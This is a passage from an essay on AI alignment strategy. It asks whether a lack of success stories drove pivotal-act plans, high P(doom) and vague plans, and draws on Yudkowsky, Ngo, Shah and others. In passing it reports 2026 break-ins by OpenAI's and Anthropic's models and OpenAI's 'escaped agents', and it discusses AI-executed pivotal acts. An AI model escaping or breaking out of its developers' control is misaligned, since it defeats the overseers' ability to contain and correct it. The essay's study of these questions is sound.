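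Anyone who hopes to change a P(doom) needs a practical way to do it. The argument that positive visions motivate people also depends on giving them actions they can take, more than its supporters suggest. The health messages that slightly outperformed warnings told people to do something specific. A reader inspired by "To Light" who wants to know what to do next will find the best answer in its least colourful part, the tests for AI systems.

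Occasionally, a benefit in a positive vision would also help to achieve that vision. Rudolf and Florence imagine AIs that negotiate for rival countries, simulate the wars those countries might fight and find a compromise that both sides prefer. Such negotiators would be very helpful in reaching an agreement like the one in Plan A. But governments would have to trust them first, and the agreement is supposed to give researchers time to build AIs that people can trust.

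A worldbuilding contest could produce more routes to a good future if teams had to start from the present, with no guarantee of peace, and judges looked for the step most likely to fail. Some teams would never get as far as 2045, and it would be useful to know where they stopped.

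## Other explanations for pivotal acts, pessimism and vague plans

More routes to a good future would change alignment strategy only if the lack of them had shaped it. Strategy also depends on how people expect AI to develop, what they have learned from existing systems, how their colleagues reason, and what rivals and governments will accept. Any of these could have led to proposals for pivotal acts, a high P(doom) or vague plans, even if the field had had plenty of success stories.

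### How suddenly AI improves

Someone who expects AI capabilities to grow very fast has a reason to look for a single decisive act. Suppose one AI project is two months ahead of its nearest rival. If the amount of research its AI can do doubles every year, the leader's AI can do about 12% more than the rival's. At that pace, the leader cannot force anything on anyone, and governments have years to respond. If the amount doubles every week, the leader's AI can do about 400 times as much, and the leader's next decision may settle the outcome before anyone else can act.

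Yudkowsky already expected something like the fast case in 2008, seven years before the Arbital article on pivotal acts. He described a "first-mover effect", in which the future depends mainly on the first mind to reach some threshold, such as the ability to improve itself.

People who knew the same stories but had different technical expectations provide a better test. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had been active on LessWrong since 2010, and in 2018 he argued that AI would improve much more gradually than Yudkowsky thought. He joined OpenAI to work on aligning systems built with current methods, and did not look for a pivotal act. In *What just happened* (2026), a series of essays on the field's last decade, Richard Ngo judges that Christiano has been proved right about the speed of progress.

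*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, says humanity is in serious trouble if AI arrives soon, improves suddenly and needs deliberate work to align. People who focus on that case are drawn to the idea of "One Winning AGI Project", which the writer blames for the creation of OpenAI. If any of the three assumptions is false, more cooperative strategies tend to look better.

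Rohin Shah accepted a similar point in an online discussion of his own, more hopeful views. A reader had argued that even one person or a few people who miss the danger could build something catastrophic. Shah said he would agree more with this argument if AI improved suddenly.

Sudden improvement can't fully explain pivotal acts, though. "AGI Ruin" allows two years before other projects catch up, which would give a government time to act, so Yudkowsky also had to believe that governments would not do enough.

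### What existing systems have shown

In 2026, a researcher who had thought about alignment for many years tried to estimate how hard the problem is. The researcher's P(doom) had fallen over the previous five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. The researcher compared the work done on AI safety with the work done on other hard problems, including P versus NP, the unsolved mathematical question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check.

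| Problem | Estimated person-years of work |
|---|---|
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety, so far | 3,600–27,000 |
| Steam engine safety, about 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry, up to the end of the Apollo programme | About 3.5 million |

These figures are very rough, and most came from language models, whose estimates for AI safety differed. The researcher concluded that alignment was harder than making steam engines safe but probably easier than Apollo, and that people had done perhaps 10% to 20% of the work. If that work had taken about 10,000 person-years, another 40,000 to 90,000 would remain.

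The researcher did not expect the field to finish its work before superintelligence arrived, and wanted it to grow more than twice as fast while people tried to slow AI down. So the researcher's P(doom) fell even though they had no story in which the work gets done in time.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports a larger change. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. A month earlier, Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. Transformer attributes the calmer mood to progress in making models behave as people want, but warns that some of the biggest problems remain. Plan A was still six months away, so it cannot explain either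 decision. Both decisions also came before news of break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which could have pushed estimates back up.

How much such evidence should count depends partly on whether current methods can lead all the way to AGI. Quintin Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, was more optimistic than Yudkowsky that they can. If they can, today's alignment techniques will probably continue to work, and their success so far is good news. That success is much weaker evidence if AGI needs a different approach.

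Stories might still influence which evidence people notice. One speaker on alignment complained that people became more worried when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely, but not less worried when later chatbots behaved normally. Someone who knows many failure stories can fit the strange chatbot into one of them, but a year of ordinary behaviour is easy to overlook. A shortage of success stories could therefore raise P(doom) indirectly, even among people who say they go by the evidence.

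### Habits of thought

Ngo blames the field's mistakes mostly on how its members reason. Their stated plan was to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities, but he argues that they did more to speed up capabilities than alignment, partly through a habit he calls "jumping down the slippery slope". People with this habit consider an outcome so inevitable that their own contribution to it hardly matters, and then become one of its main causes.

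His central example is Sam Altman's email to Elon Musk proposing what became OpenAI. Altman thought humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. *What just happened* gives another example, Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. The grant would be more than a fifth of the $133 million in donations that OpenAI reportedly received, although it looked small next to the $1 billion that donors had pledged.

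Ngo connects such decisions with emotion. He thinks people in the field often tell themselves that they need to save the world, and fear failing so much that they stop looking at the wider situation. For example, they may worry about "short timelines" without working out what the timelines are supposed to lead to. He also thinks they have treated informal arguments about AI risk as far more decisive than they are. Someone with these habits could easily arrive at a high P(doom) and a plan in which a small group rescues everyone.

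The habits could also explain some vague plans. Several researchers argued for speeding up one part of AI development now, to leave less room for a sudden jump later. Some wanted better algorithms sooner, and others wanted more investment or public awareness. Each assumed that something else would limit the pace. Ngo points out that if safety researchers find a reason to accelerate every part, nothing is left to limit the pace. Writing a complete success story would have exposed the problem, because the writer would have had to say what the limit was.

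Ngo relies mainly on published exchanges and his own recollections, and he did not check his account with most of the people in it. He discloses that he now works on agent foundations, a theoretical branch of alignment research that he thinks the field neglected. The community's shared habits, which he uses as an explanation, also cannot explain why some of its members came to expect almost certain doom while others founded AI companies.

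In the comments on *What just happened*, Wei Dai argued that people in general are bad at strategy, including those at MIRI, who had spent years planning to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps one philosopher. Another commenter doubted that a mistake was needed to explain what happened, arguing that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment and that telling more people about AGI was bound to make some of them race towards it.

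A longer reply on LessWrong questioned how much power the field had ever had. If safety advocates need the support of half a company's staff to win a dispute and have only 5%, better habits will not help them much. Restraint by the three leading companies might not have been enough either. In July 2024 Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on an index of AI capabilities, and a year later xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3. Public support looked weak too. Organisers of a protest march in Washington wanted 100,000 people to pledge to attend, but pledges rose only from 1,105 to 1,221 between 19 June and 11 August 2026, a rate at which reaching the goal would take more than 120 years.

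The reply does give the scarcity hypothesis some support. Its writer accepted that relying on Anthropic might be a mistake "if we had a different plan", but kept to that strategy because they could not find one. Krieger's remarks about vague gradual proposals had suggested a similar reason for favoring pivotal acts.

### Rivals, funders and colleagues

A company can know what it wants to happen and still avoid saying exactly when it will act. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, but left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". Google DeepMind's safety framework lets the company consider whether rivals have already released similar models with few protections. A company that sets a stricter threshold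 on its own might have to stop while its competitors continue, and this would be a reason to keep its commitments loose even if everyone who worked there had read Plan A.

The reply to Ngo describes a more precise arrangement, in which independent evaluators test every company's models and all the companies stop at the same threshold. The description takes only a few sentences, though it was written with hindsight. The idea is easy to express, so the companies' commitments were probably loose because they had not agreed to bind one another.

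Researchers also had personal reasons to be vague, since a plan is safer to publish if it doesn't name the company that has to stop. Ngo recalls that people in the field were afraid to criticize powerful colleagues. He later reread an old post that challenged this silence about AI companies and found that he had voted strongly against it, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI.

Funding also influenced which strategies grew. According to *What just happened*, Karnofsky heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 but did not take them seriously for eight years, largely because few respected experts endorsed them. He began funding AI safety through Open Philanthropy in 2015, after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had won prestigious readers. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million and university groups almost $10 million, on top of the grant to OpenAI. An Open Philanthropy employee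 said MIRI's grant was small partly because its research lacked support among AI researchers. If Ngo is right about these motives, a detailed success story without famous supporters would not have attracted much money either.

### Do narratives shape policy?

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that narratives about AI risk influence what governments do. It compares three texts: MIRI's "The Problem", the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and a statement of research philosophy from DAIR, an institute concerned with the harm AI already does to marginalised people. The paper examines what future each text describes, who gains and loses in it, what role science plays, and how far people can still change course.

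Oldenburg and Papyshev found that all three texts present the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt one remedy. MIRI's remedy is a worldwide ability to switch off AI development, Andreessen's is free markets, and DAIR's is pressure from affected communities. They think such narratives make governments consider fewer options. Andreessen's manifesto is very hopeful, so by their account a positive vision can also narrow people's choices.

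This method can show what a text assumes, but not what it caused. Oldenburg and Papyshev point to policies that resemble the narratives, such as the 2023 US executive order, which used a computing power threshold to decide which models to regulate. But officials may have chosen computing power because it is easy to measure. The MIRI text dates from 2025, so it cannot have influenced that order, although MIRI had made similar arguments for years. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how the ideas reach policymakers, and leave that question to future interviews.

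Dated documents would provide a better test. An earlier study that Oldenburg and Papyshev cite analysed 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act. Researchers could look for claims that appeared first in those responses and then in later drafts of the law. To measure the effect on alignment strategy, they would have to do the same with research plans and grant decisions.

### Pessimists who began with a vision

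Early AI safety writers were hopeful. Rudolf and Florence trace the movement to SL4, a mailing list where Yudkowsky and others wanted to bring about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. According to a comment on *What just happened*, by 2010 Yudkowsky had turned from speeding up AI to making it friendly, but the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed MIRI) as a whole had not yet followed him.

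They had a goal and a plan for reaching it, in which MIRI would develop the theory and then build the AI itself. Wei Dai recalls that this was still the plan in about 2013, and that by 2016 MIRI was moving to a limited AI that would perform a pivotal act. Yudkowsky later said in an interview, "I did my crying in 2015." The commenter who quotes this takes it to mean that he had concluded, presumably after OpenAI was founded, that superintelligence would arrive before anyone knew how to align it.

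If the commenter is right, Yudkowsky had a positive vision before he became a pessimist. He would have despaired seven years before he wrote "There's no plan", and two years before his organisation, MIRI, published its eight-step account of how things might go well, one of the field's more detailed success stories. One person's history can't show how most people come to their estimates, but it does show that a positive vision is not enough to prevent pessimism.

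### Optimists without a detailed story

In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson, who were all relatively hopeful about AI (Bergal, 2020, *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*). AI Impacts chose them for their optimism, so the interviews show how hopeful researchers reasoned but not how many researchers were hopeful.

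Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, gave the best-known estimate. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further action by people concerned about the long-term future. He called the figure extremely rough and gave it before adjusting for other researchers' views. It leaves out catastrophes that people survive and extinctions with other causes, such as a war fought with AI-designed weapons, so it does not correspond to a P(doom) of 10%.

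Bergal (2019) explains in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* that Shah mainly expected AI to develop gradually and researchers to correct safety problems as they appeared. He also thought more capable systems would be easier to understand, because they would use many of the same concepts as people. In *AN #80*, an issue of his newsletter, Shah wrote that his main reason for optimism was that people would see problems in advance and solve them, since "nobody wants to build unaligned AI".

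The newsletter covers four of the interviews. It reports that the researchers were all fairly unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and thought sudden jumps in ability unlikely. They also expected the problem to become easier once people had seen more powerful systems, and expected ordinary AI researchers to work on it when the evidence improved. Christiano was optimistic largely because he was more uncertain than the pessimists were.

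These are general reasons to expect success, and they don't specify which problems will appear, who will fix them, or when the danger will be over. A month later, Wei Dai credited Shah with the scenario in which world powers limit AI while researchers gain time, so Shah did know of at least one success story. But his main reasons for the 90% concerned researchers fixing their own systems, and did not require governments to limit AI.

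One reader doubted that researchers would fix problems properly, citing a popular kind of image generator that made convincing pictures but never produced some types of image. Developers had kept using it and patched the fault without really solving it. Shah answered that users may have preferred attractive pictures to varied ones, and that he would be more worried by cases in which a quick fix had done serious harm. He expected people to respond differently to a danger that was both grave and well supported by evidence.

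The suspensions of work at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 partly support Shah's view, but they came after the break-ins, and he had expected people to see problems in advance. Shah, who now leads AGI safety at Google DeepMind, said in a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that a model like Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and that a change meant to improve safety can affect the others in unanticipated ways. Developers may therefore find a problem hard to fix even when they sincerely want to fix it.

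### Which came first

Pessimism could also have caused the shortage of success stories, as Rudolf and Florence suggested. Someone who believes every route fails has little reason to spend months describing one, and may feel dishonest doing so. Yudkowsky's history fits this causal order, but other pessimists, including Hubinger and Kokotajlo, did write success stories. Fear of failure seems to have led some people to look for a way to avoid it.

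Changes in the field's mood offer a rough test of both directions. If too few success stories made people pessimistic, pessimism should have peaked when there were fewest. LessWrong's success tag had almost no posts in 2019, yet a commenter on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* questioned whether Shah's 90% was unusual among safety researchers that year. A commenter on *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* thought people had been much more pessimistic in 2023 than in 2024 or 2025. By 2023, most of the posts under the success tag already existed. This counts against the scarcity hypothesis, but two commenters' impressions are much weaker evidence than a yearly survey of the same people would be.

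Dated records of what individuals believed and wrote would be more useful. If the shortage causes pessimism, people should lower their P(doom) soon after reading a convincing success story, even when they learned nothing new about AI. If pessimism causes the shortage, a writer's P(doom) should rise before the hopeful writing stops. A change in technical beliefs could also cause both. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will improve suddenly may raise her P(doom) and give up on gradual routes in the same week.

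Plan A was released in July 2026, the same month as OpenAI's disclosure about its escaped agents and the AI workers' statement on slowing down, so any of the three could explain why someone's estimate changed that summer. Researchers could test Plan A's effect separately by giving some people Plan A to read, others an equally detailed failure story and others nothing, and asking all of them for estimates before, immediately afterwards and six months later.

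Testing the reverse direction would require access to unpublished work. MIRI, for example, kept some of its strategic thinking private. If pessimists write success stories but don't publish them, counting published posts would miss those stories.
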